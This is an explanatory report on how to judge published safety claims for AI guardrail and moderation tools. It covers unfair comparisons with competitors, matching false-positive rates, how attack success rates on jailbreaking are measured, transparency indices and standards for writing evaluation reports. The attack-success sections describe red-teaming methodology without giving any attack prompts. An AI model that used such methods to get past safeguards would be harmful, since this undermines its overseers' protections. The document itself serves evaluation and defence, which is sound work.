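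Pinterest reports that, in three unnamed policy areas, its sampling method found 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violations as a simpler method with the same number of labels. It also gives the smallest weekly change it can usually detect in each area, between 5.0% and 6.5% of the area's average rate, so a reader would know to be wary of a reported 3% improvement. It describes a simulation in enough detail for outsiders to repeat, which lets them check the statistical method but not how much harmful content Pinterest users see.

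A company could also report a range for the starting rate. If between 0.1% and 0.5% of views were harmful, a 30% reduction means 3 to 15 fewer harmful views in every 10,000. That is often precise enough to decide whether a tool is worth its cost.

If even a range is too revealing, the company can give a confidence interval for the ratio. From an interval of 23% to 36% around a 30% reduction, readers can infer that the test included roughly 1,000 harmful items before the change, assuming equal samples. They can't work out the harm rate unless the company also gives the sample size, so confidentiality is a poor reason for omitting the interval. The company can also report exact counts from a public test, with and without the safeguard, since these reveal nothing about its users.

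Companies may already have some absolute figures in their records. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, proposes counting successful appeals, in which a platform reverses its own decision on the original evidence. This count is a minimum for wrongful removals, because many people never appeal. It can therefore show that a filter exceeded the company's stated limit on mistakes, but not that the filter stayed within it.

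## Checking comparisons with competitors' tools

A competitor's product is a difficult baseline. The authors of a paper choose the test and the settings, and they usually know their own tool much better than the other one, so a comparison can easily be unfair without anyone intending it. Readers can work through six questions in order:

1. Does the policy behind the test match the policy each tool enforces?
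2. Which version of each tool did the authors test, and on what date?
3. Did each tool receive its input in a suitable format, with the same amount of help?
4. Do the authors compare recall at the same false-positive rate?
5. Did any of the tools train on data from the test's source?
6. Who paid for the comparison, and does anyone involved sell one of the tools?

### When a tool enforces a different policy

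Suppose a test has 1,000 harmful prompts, 100 in each of ten categories. The paper's own tool catches 85% of the prompts in every category. A competitor's tool covers only six of the categories, and it catches 95% of the prompts in those six and none in the other four.

| | Authors' tool catches | Rival catches |
|---|---|---|
| Six shared categories (600 prompts) | 510 (85%) | 570 (95%) |
| Four other categories (400 prompts) | 340 (85%) | 0 (0%) |
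| All ten categories (1,000 prompts) | 850 (85%) | 570 (57%) |

If the paper prints only the last row, its own tool leads by 28 points, even though the rival is better in every category that both tools cover. A customer who needs only those six categories should prefer the rival, assuming similar false-positive rates. A customer who sees every kind of harm would also catch more with the rival if those six categories made up more than about 89% of the harm (0.85/0.95). A paper should therefore report results by category and list the categories each tool is claimed to cover.

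A mismatch between the tool's policy and the test's can also add false positives. If a competitor's tool is designed to block gambling content and the test's policy allows it, the test counts those blocks as errors.

Meta ran into this problem with its first guardrail model. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, wrote a policy with six categories, trained the model on it, and compared the model with older moderation tools that had their own fixed policies. Their main measure was PR-AUC, which covers all thresholds:

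| Test | Llama Guard | OpenAI's moderation API | Google's Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard led OpenAI's tool by 0.181 on Meta's test and trailed it by 0.009 on OpenAI's. The results by category explain part of the difference. OpenAI's tool had no category for illegal weapons and scored 0.035 on Meta's weapons prompts, compared with 0.798 for Llama Guard and about 0.02 for random guessing. On violence and hate, which both tools covered, Llama Guard's lead was much smaller (0.857 to 0.666).

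Shared category names don't guarantee a fair comparison either. Both tools covered sexual content, but OpenAI's scored only 0.231 on Meta's prompts. OpenAI's tool may have been a weak classifier, or OpenAI may have drawn the line between acceptable and unacceptable content differently from Meta. Inan and colleagues acknowledge that two policies can differ in this way even when their categories match exactly.

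The Llama Guard paper handled comparisons with competitors' tools well for 2023 by reporting results on one test from its own developers, one from a competitor, and one from a third party. A reader who saw only the first row of the table would greatly overestimate Llama Guard's advantage on policies written by others.

### Versions and prompt formats

"Llama Guard" now refers to several models that can perform very differently. *PolyGuard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrail models in eight fields, including law, finance and social media, with detailed results in its preprint, *POLY-GUARD*. On Instagram's rules, average F1 rose from 0.294 for the first Llama Guard to 0.605 for the fourth, so a 2025 paper whose tool outperformed the first version would have used a much weaker competitor than the one Meta then offered. But newer versions don't always do better. On rules drawn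 from the EU AI Act, the second version scored 0.478 and the fourth only 0.053.

For a downloadable model, the exact version is enough. For a hosted one, readers also need the date of the test.

The input format can also change which tool scores higher, so a paper could get a different winner by choosing a different format. One of Kang and colleagues' tests used rules from the American Bar Association. When the tools were given only the user's request, IBM's Granite Guardian 3B had an F1 of 0.760 and WildGuard, a model from the research institute AI2, had 0.703. When they were also given the chatbot's reply, Granite Guardian's F1 fell to 0.052, while WildGuard's was 0.708.

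Adding examples to the prompt can also change which tool scores higher. On OpenAI's moderation set, Llama Guard scored 0.837 with Meta's policy and 0.847 with OpenAI's categories. When the prompt also included two to four examples per category, it scored 0.872, above the 0.856 scored by OpenAI's own tool. That result is useful to customers willing to write examples, but it isn't a comparison of the two tools as supplied.

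Guardrail models often expect a particular prompt template, so testing them all with the same one could put some at a disadvantage. A fairer comparison uses each developer's recommended template and gives every tool that accepts a policy the same policy and the same number of examples.

### Matching false-positive rates

A score of 0.5 from one tool may mean something quite different from a score of 0.5 from another. PR-AUC avoids this problem, but some tools return only a verdict. To include these, Inan and colleagues added an appendix with every threshold set to 0.5. It gives precision and recall but not false-positive rates. Readers can estimate those from the share of harmful prompts, *h*, which was about 48%:

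false-positive rate = recall × *h* × (1 − precision) / (precision × (1 − *h*))

| Tool | Recall | Precision | Estimated false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 86.4% | 88.0% | 11% |
| OpenAI's moderation API | 25.0% | 87.4% | 3% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 51.5% | 78.8% | 13% |
| Perspective API | 21.9% | 81.7% | 5% |
| GPT-4 | 94.7% | 71.7% | 35% |

At a threshold of 0.5, OpenAI's tool appears to have missed three-quarters of the harmful prompts, but it wrongly flagged far fewer harmless ones than Llama Guard did. It would have caught more harmful prompts with a lower threshold. The tool also returns its own yes-or-no result, so its customers may not use the 0.5 threshold.

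The comparison with Azure, Microsoft's filter, is more informative because the false-positive rates are close. Llama Guard caught many more harmful prompts than Azure and raised slightly fewer false alarms, so it clearly did better on Meta's policy. GPT-4 caught more harmful prompts than Llama Guard but flagged about three times as many harmless ones, and the table can't show which would catch more at the same false-positive rate.

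For a fair comparison, authors can choose a tolerable false-positive rate, such as 1%, and use one set of harmless prompts to find the threshold at which each tool reaches it. They then measure recall on a different set. With 1,000 harmless prompts, the margin of error on a 1% rate is about ±0.6 percentage points, so matching the rates precisely takes several thousand prompts.

If a competitor's tool returns only verdicts, without scores, researchers can still adjust the threshold of their own tool. Meta, for example, could have raised Llama Guard's threshold until it flagged 3% of harmless prompts, then compared its recall with OpenAI's 25%. Results at the default settings are also worth reporting, since many customers never change them.

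### Training sources and financial ties

Llama Guard had another advantage on Meta's test. The team labelled about 14,000 examples, trained the model on a random three-quarters of them and kept the rest for testing. Llama Guard was therefore trained on prompts from the same source as the test, labelled by the same in-house experts, while the competing tools were not. This is a good reason to give more weight to the other two tests, although it isn't contamination in itself.

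Financial interests are obvious when a company compares its own product with someone else's, but harder to see in an academic paper or a sponsored benchmark. A useful disclosure includes who paid, which authors work for or own part of a vendor, and whether a vendor chose the tests or saw the results before publication. A tie to a vendor is a reason to look closely at the settings, but it doesn't show that the result is wrong.

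### Azure's near-zero score on the EU AI Act

PolyGuard's main table reports an F1 of 2.50 and a recall of 1.30, both out of 100, for Azure AI Content Safety on rules from the EU AI Act.

The main table gives Azure an F1 of 2.5 and a recall of 1.3 out of 100, but even these low scores are probably ten times too high because of a misplaced decimal point. Averaging Azure's results for the 27 categories in the appendix gives 0.25 and 0.13, which would mean Azure caught about one harmful item in 770. The appendix's own averages for Azure are also lower than the main table's, at 0.002 and 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 18 tools have the same scores in both places, apart from rounding.

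| Tool | F1 | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 0.679 | 79.3% | 56.0% |
| MDJudge 2 | 0.640 | 71.5% | 50.7% |
| WildGuard | 0.566 | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.053 | 3.8% | 14.2% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 0.002 | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| A tool that flags everything | 0.667 | 100% | 100% |

The last row is calculated, based on a test set in which half the items are harmful. Only Granite Guardian scores higher, by just 0.012. WildGuard flagged a larger share of the harmless items than of the harmful ones. The high F1 scores in this test are therefore not evidence that the other tools understood the rules.

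Azure's score is low mainly because the test covers content that Microsoft doesn't claim its filter detects. Microsoft lists four categories for the filter: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. In one of Kang and colleagues' sample prompts, an imaginary executive asks for help with a system that rates citizens on their finances and social behaviour. The EU AI Act restricts social scoring, but the request doesn't fall into any of Microsoft's four categories.

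The way the team generated the test may also explain why Azure flagged harmless items more often than harmful ones. They told a language model to make the harmful requests subtle. For the harmless ones, they suggested words such as "suicide" and "extremist" to make the test harder. A filter for self-harm and violence could easily flag requests containing those words.

The team kept each tool's default configuration. Azure grades content by severity, so a tester has to decide which level counts as a flag, and the team doesn't state its choice in the description of the experiment. A stricter setting might have caught more in some of the other tests, but it probably wouldn't have helped much with social scoring.

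The result shows that a company can't rely on Azure's default filter to catch requests for help with AI practices that the Act restricts. It doesn't show that the filter performs badly on the categories it covers, or that a company using it would break the law. The social media results are better evidence of its quality. On Instagram's rules about suicide, self-injury and eating disorders, which overlap with one of Azure's categories, the filter's F1 was 0.438. LLM Guard, which ran on GPT-4o in this test, scored 0.809.

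The paper lists two of its nine authors as affiliated with Virtue AI, which sells guardrail products, and names the company as a funder in its acknowledgements. None of the 19 tested tools is Virtue AI's, so the ranking doesn't directly promote its products, though a vendor may still benefit from evidence that existing tools have gaps. The paper links to its data and code, so readers can rerun the tests.

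### Attack success rates that measure different things

Many papers compare systems by attack success rate, the share of attempts to get a harmful reply that succeed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), all at Microsoft, argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that these comparisons often can't show which system is safer or which attack is stronger.

They say a comparison of two rates is meaningful if it meets two conditions. First, the rates must estimate comparable quantities. A medical trial would fail this condition if it compared two-year survival with a new drug to three-year survival with the old one. Second, each rate must validly measure what it is supposed to estimate, which requires suitable prompts and an accurate judge.

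One published comparison reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two attack methods. The testers generated 392 replies to each harmful request with the first method and scored the most promising one, but generated a single reply with the second. If each reply had a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 would be 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The first method may still be better, but the two percentages don't establish that. The same problem arises if a company gives attackers one try against its own filter and hundreds against a competitor's.

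Unsuitable prompts can distort a comparison even when the number of tries is equal. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that a benchmark had used to test compliance with OpenAI's rules on political activities. They judged that answering would clearly break the rules for one prompt, was borderline for seven, and was clearly fine for two. A system that answered all ten would have a 100% attack success rate, even though nine of its answers may have been acceptable.

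A judge whose error rates differ between systems, a problem discussed earlier, can distort a comparison badly. In a hypothetical example, two systems each give a harmful reply half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. With 1,000 replies from each, the counts would be:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
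| Harmful replies | 500 | 500 |
| Harmful replies the judge flags | 380 | 450 |
| Harmless replies the judge flags | 80 | 150 |
| Measured attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks 14 points worse only because the judge flags its replies more readily. Chouldechova and colleagues say that studies rarely check the judge separately for each system. They also found that many papers define attack success rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of their released code, so readers may not be able to tell whether two rates are comparable.

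Their argument applies to rates, not to every use of an attack, because a single harmful reply is still good evidence that a system can fail.

### GuardBench and Artificial Analysis

Independent testers can avoid some of these problems because they have no product to favour. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre created GuardBench, which combines 40 datasets and covers five languages. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places on the GuardBench leaderboard. The four best scored 85% or 86%, and the best model from another company scored 82%.

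Outsiders designed the test, and IBM's models did well in languages missing from their safety training, both of which count in IBM's favour. However, IBM Research doesn't say what the percentages measure or how many harmless items each model flagged. The average over 40 datasets also combines many policies, so the model with the highest average may not be the best tool for any one of them. Several of the six IBM models in the top ten are successive versions of the same model, so their places don't represent six separate successes.

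Granite Guardian 3.2 5B placed third in one test but caught only about half of the harmful prompts in Young's test. The two tests used different prompts and policies, so both results can be correct. A customer should look for the test that most resembles its own traffic before considering the ranking.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, published a more recent comparison, *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. It is easier to check because it gives the datasets, the settings and the full text of the prompts its testers added. Each tool classified the same 7,232 prompts from three public datasets, and the results include recall and the share of harmless prompts let through. A tool that scores higher on both did better on those prompts, whatever thresholds the tools used.

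The tools didn't all use the same policy. One NVIDIA model used its own list of 23 categories, including sexual content and profanity. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard received a policy that Artificial Analysis wrote, which allows a steamy romance scene between consenting adults and doesn't mention profanity. The testers scored both models against the same labels. They also acknowledge that they gave Google's ShieldGemma a broader task than the four categories Google advertises.

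The headline score is the average of the F1 scores on the three datasets, weighted equally. XSTest has 450 prompts and ToxicChat has 5,083, so each XSTest prompt counts roughly eleven times as much as a ToxicChat prompt. Equal weighting is reasonable because ToxicChat would otherwise dominate the average, but a different weighting could change the order of closely matched tools.

WildGuard may have had an advantage, because AI2 made both the model and one of the three datasets. The speed results also need care, because the testers timed OpenAI's moderation tool through its online service and ran all the others on their own machines. Only OpenAI's time could include internet delays.

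The comparison is labeled "In partnership with NVIDIA" and includes several NVIDIA models. Artificial Analysis says it conducted the analysis independently, but doesn't say whether NVIDIA paid for it or helped choose the datasets. It could clarify each point in a sentence. Anyone can rerun most of the tests, because the prompts are public and so are most of the models' weights.

### Comparing systems without labelled answers

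Sometimes a customer has to choose between systems when no suitable test set exists. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) considers a Norwegian public agency that wants to know which of several language models is safest for its users. The paper's tool, SimpleAudit, compares whole models, but the same approach could work for models with different filters.

A language model called the auditor questions each candidate about a fixed set of scenarios, and a judge model rates the conversations for severity. The researchers treat the scenarios, rating rules, auditor, judge, settings and number of runs as a single measuring instrument. Changing any of them creates a new instrument, so readers shouldn't compare scores from before and after the change.

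Without correct answers to check against, they looked for three signs that the instrument worked:

- It separated ordinary models from versions with their refusal behaviour removed. AUC was at least 0.89 with the more capable auditors and judges.
- The choice of tested model explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of auditor or judge. The partial η² values, which measure how much each factor matters, were 0.52, 0.28 and 0.25.
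- Repeated runs gave stable results. For ordinary models, a single run was typically 8.3 points away from the ten-run average on a 100-point scale, but an average of nine runs was only 0.9 points away.

The researchers then compared two model families, Borealis and Google's Gemma 3, on 36 Norwegian scenarios. At the largest size, Borealis scored 6 points higher overall and failed critically in 15.3% of cases, against 22.8% for Gemma. In the language category, however, Borealis's critical failure rate was 3.8 points higher than Gemma's. An agency that cared most about language would not see this in a single overall ranking.

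Gautam and colleagues argue that differences between models are more reliable than absolute scores, because a judge that is too strict will be too strict with every model. This holds only if the judge makes similar mistakes on every model, an assumption Chouldechova and colleagues question. Gautam and colleagues compared judges with one another, not with people, and didn't measure how much of the judges' disagreement cancels out when models are compared. Their three checks show that the instrument responds to differences between models but, as they acknowledge, can't show that a higher score means a safer public service.

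They also argue that a tool for choosing between vendors is more credible if none of those vendors controls it. Disclosure is still necessary with an independent tool, because the choice of auditor can change the result. A weak auditor may miss problems, while a very strong one can make every model fail and hide the differences between them. Since SimpleAudit is open source, a vendor that dislikes the result can repeat the test with another auditor and publish both results.

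### Contracts that restrict benchmarking

A company may leave a competitor unnamed because of a contract. Some software licences contain DeWitt clauses, which forbid customers to publish benchmark results without the vendor's permission. The clauses are named after David DeWitt, a database researcher whose published tests angered Oracle in the 1980s. Other contracts allow publication if the customer gives enough detail for someone else to repeat the test.

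The customer's agreement and the terms in force on the day of the test determine whether either kind of clause covers a particular safety product. Kang and colleagues published results for named hosted tools from Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Artificial Analysis did so for OpenAI's. This doesn't show that every customer is allowed to do the same, since a large company may have negotiated different terms.

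If a contract is the reason for an omission, the paper should say so and, if possible, quote the clause. Otherwise readers can't distinguish a legal restriction from a decision to leave the name out. The paper can also add a named competitor that anyone can download, such as Granite Guardian or WildGuard. Both are available under the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't restrict the publication of test results. A claim that a tool beats "commercial filter A" by 15 points is much easier to judge if the paper also reports how both tools compare with one of these models on the same test.

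## How often papers withhold evidence, and why

A restrictive contract is only one possible reason for an omission. The conferences don't record the reasons or count how many papers withhold evidence, so anyone who wants a release rate has to check the papers themselves. ACL's bibliographic file for the EMNLP 2025 industry track gives the title, authors and page numbers of all 193 papers, but it has no field for released data or code. In their overview of the ACL 2026 track, Li, Rehm and Tu count 61 talks and 92 posters but don't count the datasets.

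Comparing industry authors with academic ones takes more work because the file gives authors' names but not their employers, and many teams include both, as they did at the first NAACL industry track. A fair comparison would also have to account for the kind of data each team used. A company team that tests a filter on customers' messages may have no right to release them, a problem that a university team using a public dataset doesn't have, so a lower release rate for companies wouldn't by itself show that their researchers are less willing to share.

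### Safety papers in two industry tracks

Judging by title, ten of the 193 EMNLP papers concern safety or content moderation, as do at least eleven of the 153 papers in the ACL 2026 industry volume, *The 64th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2026). These counts exclude papers about factual errors and papers mainly about attack methods, such as one on generating stealthy jailbreak prompts.

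Eleven of these 21 papers deal with what people and advertisers post, such as hate speech and short videos. Only the other ten seem to be about the safety of AI systems themselves, so a release rate could change a lot depending on whether it included the moderation papers. *ℛ3* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) and *SSR-A* (Te, Xue and colleagues, 2026) are among the borderline cases, because they describe tools that repair advertisements after a moderation system has rejected them, which is neither testing nor filtering.

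The 21 papers also come from fewer than 21 teams. RAVEN++, ARGUS, SSR-A and ℛ3 share two authors, Liqun Liu and Peng Shu, and two papers on short videos share six. One team's decision about releasing code could therefore move the code-release rate by 19 percentage points. Even a complete count would be only a rough guide to other years. If ten of the 21 papers released code, the rate would be 48%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 28% to 68%, and the overlap between teams makes the real uncertainty larger.

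Abstracts are an unreliable guide to what papers release. Of the first 17 in ACL's listing of the EMNLP track, only two announce a release, and neither is about safety. SAGE's abstract is among the other 15, although the paper refers readers to a code repository. The abstract of VENUS, a tool that finds videos matching a written policy, gives the size of its test set (57,000 videos and 13 policies) but doesn't state whether outsiders can use it, so the abstract alone isn't enough to classify the test set as public or withheld.

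Earlier sections described three of the EMNLP papers in enough detail to compare what they release:

| Paper | Data | Code | Prompts | Absolute results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | All generated data, according to the paper | Public repository | Main prompts printed, with longer versions in the repository | Yes |
| IBM's policy-adherence tool | Public, according to the paper | Public, according to the paper | Examples printed | Yes |
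| TikTok's short-video governance | No release announced in the preprint | No release announced in the preprint | A sample printed | Yes |

These three papers were chosen to illustrate different problems. They aren't a random sample, and none comes from ACL 2026, so although two of the three release their code, we can't use that to estimate the rate for either track or for the field. The table does show that a team can report its results fully without releasing anything.

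PolyNorm, a tool in the same track that prepares text for speech synthesis, is an example of the reverse. Its abstract announces a public multilingual dataset but doesn't name the production system used for comparison. Labeling the paper "open" or "closed" would hide this difference, so a useful survey would record each item separately.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on what they disclose about their main foundation models. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models on which many other products run. The index began in 2023, and this was its third edition.

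The researchers asked 23 companies to submit reports on their practices. For six of the 13 companies they scored (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI), they collected the information themselves. AI agents helped with the search, and the researchers checked everything the agents found. They scored each company on 100 indicators, of which 34 cover the resources used to build its flagship model, 30 cover the model itself and 36 cover its use.

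The average score was 40.69 out of 100, but the companies fell into three very different groups:

| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and earned six points that no other company did. xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14.

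Several indicators resemble questions a reader would ask about a safety tool. One is whether the company measures and publishes the effect of its mitigations (the safeguards it adds after the main stage of training). Another is whether it releases the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat that measurement. A company could satisfy the first but not the second if it published scores with and without a safeguard but withheld the test prompts.

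Wan and colleagues found that companies generally publish evaluations of their flagship models, but often with too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. The indicator for this disclosure covers capability tests, so a company could satisfy it without checking its safety tests for overlap.

The index can't be used to estimate how often safety papers release their evidence, because a company may be more or less open about its safety tools than about its flagship model. IBM scored 95, but neither of its Granite Guardian papers links to the training set or the individual labels. Meta and Alibaba are in the middle group, although both have published the weights of guardrail models.

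Published weights are also a poor guide to what else a company discloses, including how it made and tested its model. Among companies whose flagship models have public weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

### Why the index fell from 58 to about 41

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. (The 2025 abstract shortens the last figure to 40, though it rounds to 41, so accounts of the fall can differ by a point.) It would be wrong to conclude that companies withdrew almost a third of what they had disclosed, because three other things changed between 2024 and 2025:

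- The researchers substantially revised the 100 indicators, adding questions on how companies acquire data and monitor the use of their models.
- They scored some companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. xAI's 14 points pulled the average down without any change in xAI's behaviour.
- In 2024, all 14 companies in the index submitted reports. In 2025 the researchers had to collect the information for six of the 13, and a company that doesn't submit a report may miss points for facts it would have given if it had.

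Some of the decline is probably real. Wan and colleagues list six companies whose scores fell: Amazon by 2 points, Anthropic by 5, Google by 6, OpenAI by 14, Meta by 29 and Mistral by 37. New entrants can't explain these falls, although the revised indicators might explain part of them. Meta and Mistral account for 66 of the 93 points lost, so the typical fall was much smaller than the average.

The clearest sign that a company is disclosing less is that it stops publishing information it used to publish. AI21 Labs gave figures for its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it remained one of the three highest scorers. Readers can compare successive papers on a safety tool in the same way. If an earlier paper gave the false-positive rate and a later one leaves it out, readers at least know that the company was once able to measure and publish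 it.

### Five interviews with benchmark developers

Interviews can reveal practices that never appear in papers. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks, four in industry and one in academia. They held the interviews between November 2025 and January 2026, and each lasted about an hour.

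The industry participants described internal evaluations built on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback rather than published benchmarks. Li, Tang and colleagues also cite a 2025 interview study by Hardy and colleagues, which found that practitioners often build internal evaluation tools they consider more relevant than public benchmarks but rarely share them.

A company may publish an accurate score on a public benchmark because outsiders can compare it, but base its decision to deploy on internal tests that the paper never mentions. A paper that calls a tool safe enough to deploy should therefore state which tests informed that decision, even if the results are private.

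One participant, who had worked on evaluations for more than ten years, thought companies often develop and publicise safety benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign". He also saw no clear consequences for a product that scores badly. Another participant worried that benchmarks could give developers a false sense of safety, because she had often found them to be of poor quality. Only the remark about PR concerns companies' motives, and it is one person's impression.

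A third participant's team had put its benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and presented it at a conference, but still didn't know whether anyone had adopted it. If this is common, a researcher who asks a manager for time to prepare a release may have little evidence that anyone used the last one.

Five interviews can show that these practices and opinions exist, but not how common they are. Even if the four industry participants had been a random sample who all avoided published benchmarks, the true share of practitioners who do so could be as low as 40% (the lower end of an exact 95% interval). They weren't a random sample, since the researchers recruited through their own professional networks and social media. Five interviews can also miss motives. One that applies to one practitioner in ten would come up in a random sample of five only about 41% of the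 time, assuming everyone who had it mentioned it.

The participants were also talking about benchmarks, which people usually build to share. Someone who wrote a paper about a private filter might give different reasons for withholding evidence. Li, Tang and colleagues call their work an early snapshot, which seems right.

### Organisational reasons for omissions

Privacy, dangerous content and contamination can all justify withholding test data, as an earlier section explained. Other reasons have more to do with how companies work. The evidence for them varies a lot:

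| Possible reason | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody asked for the information | Companies published many new facts when the index requested reports in 2024 | Documented, for flagship models |
| Disclosure is a low priority | Companies that put more effort into the index scored higher | Documented as a correlation |
| Secrecy | Pinterest withheld absolute harm rates, citing legal and regulatory obligations | Documented in one paper, otherwise mostly inferred |
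| Little reward for release | One benchmark team didn't know if anyone used its work | One account, otherwise inferred |
| Publicity | One interviewee thought companies publish benchmarks for this reason | One person's opinion |
| Staff time | Releases need preparation and maintenance | Inferred |
| Legal review | Data and code may need separate approval | Inferred |

The evidence is strongest that companies disclose more when asked. The researchers based the first edition of the index only on what companies had already made public. For the second, they asked the companies for reports, and each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Wan and colleagues attribute much of the rise in the average score, from 37 to 58, to these disclosures. Three of the companies got roughly half their points from the new information.

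So companies sometimes disclose what they left out when someone asks. But the new disclosures were mostly statements of fact, such as how much compute a company had used, how it enforced its usage policies, or that it used no human labour to create training data. A reviewer may therefore be more likely to get the number of harmful items in a test set than the items themselves.

Effort and priority are harder to separate from other causes. Companies that prepared their own reports and had more contact with the researchers scored considerably higher. Their extra effort may have led them to disclose more, or companies with less to hide may have been more willing to make the effort. Wan and colleagues think the wide range of scores mainly reflects how much each company prioritizes transparency, since a pressure that affected all companies equally would have produced more similar scores.

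Customers may affect that priority. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask for documentation before they buy. This is an inference, and Amazon is only in the middle group even though the researchers also class it as focused on business customers.

Wan and colleagues also conjecture that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one. Their evidence is that all five companies they scored from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, ranked in the middle. If the scores had been random, all five would have landed in the middle seven places only about 1.6% of the time. But the researchers noticed the pattern after seeing the scores, and five similar companies could rank close together for other reasons, such as similar legal advice.

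Conference incentives probably work similarly. An ACL industry paper can pass review without public code or data, so the authors may gain little from releasing them. They do gain from a strong headline result, which the company can use in its marketing. But publicity can also encourage openness. IBM advertises the openness of its Granite models, which gives it a reason to keep releasing things.

A paper may leave out the number of test examples or a confidence interval because of a page limit, lack of time or an oversight. These reasons are at least as plausible as secrecy, which is a weak explanation because neither detail would be much use to a competitor or an attacker. A reader can't tell which reason applies.

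Releasing a dataset takes more work than it may seem. Before publication, someone has to remove personal details, write documentation and check that the files reproduce the published scores. Afterwards, someone has to answer questions and correct mistakes, as IBM has done for Granite Guardian, though the researchers may have moved on to another project. Staff time may not be the cause of a particular omission, but it's a good reason not to assume that unreleased files contain something embarrassing.

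Legal review could also lead authors to withhold evidence. Approval of a paper doesn't necessarily cover the release of its test set, which may contain customers' messages or text from another company's model. If the test set isn't approved before the deadline, the authors have to submit without it. They may intend to release it later and never do so, or the lawyers may refuse. Readers can't tell which happened unless the authors explain.

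## Verifying a claim without publishing the evidence

When a company can't release its test set, outsiders can still check its results. The table lists five ways to do this, roughly from weakest to strongest. A company can combine any of them with the partial substitutes described earlier, such as a random sample of test items.

| Check | What it can prove | Main cost | What readers still take on trust |
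|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller written report | The evidence, as described, supports the claim | Writing time | The description is accurate |
| Hash published in advance | Nobody changed the test set afterwards | Almost nothing | The test is fair and the score is correct |
| Hidden test | Different tools took the same test, which their developers hadn't seen | Running the test and keeping it up to date | The organisation that runs it |
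| Confidential review of artefacts | The code works and, if reviewers rerun it, gives the published score | Reviewers' time and the authors' preparation | The data and labels are sound |
| Audit | The score is correct and the test suits the claim | Fees, staff time and security | The auditor is independent and the product hasn't changed since |

### STREAM

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what a good written report should contain. They wrote the standard for tests of whether an AI model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but most of its questions suit any safety test. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

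| Group | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger the test measures, the scores that would show a model has or lacks the ability, and an example question |
| Test construction and scoring | The number and type of questions, who or what graded the answers, and how reliable the grading was |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards in place, and how the testers tried to get the model's best performance |
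| Performance | Typical or best scores, uncertainty, number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Human scores or another comparison |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would overturn it, and any notable disagreement about it |

A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. Only the report itself counts, so it earns nothing for a human score that appears only in the benchmark's original paper.

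If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the company can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement. The company then loses no points for the omission. The statement is most useful if it describes what the body checked, since readers would learn very little from one that only confirms receipt of the files.

STREAM assesses only how a test is reported, so a badly designed test can earn full marks. Readers would still have the information they need to see its flaws.

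Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19. (Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so they don't all apply to the same test.)

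Taken together, the reports did better, with 16 of the 23 criteria partly or fully met by at least one of them. Companies could therefore improve a lot by copying one another. But no report included an example question, fully described how the testers had prompted the model, or stated what result would overturn its conclusions.

Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were unusually detailed, so a typical report of the time would probably have done worse. All three came out before STREAM, so they don't show whether companies have followed the standard since.

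Companies may not agree that all these details should be public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* puts key findings and study limitations in a public tier. It limits in-depth evaluation methods to trusted networks, and private datasets to private disclosure. Some of the details listed in STREAM, such as a full account of how testers prompted the model, could fall into the trusted-network tier.

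### Evaluation Cards

STREAM requires a person to read each report. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, instead built a system that collects facts about a test from several databases and displays them together. Their framework draws on 52 papers and covers a test's design, preparation, execution, later maintenance and publication. Authors don't have to fill in every field.

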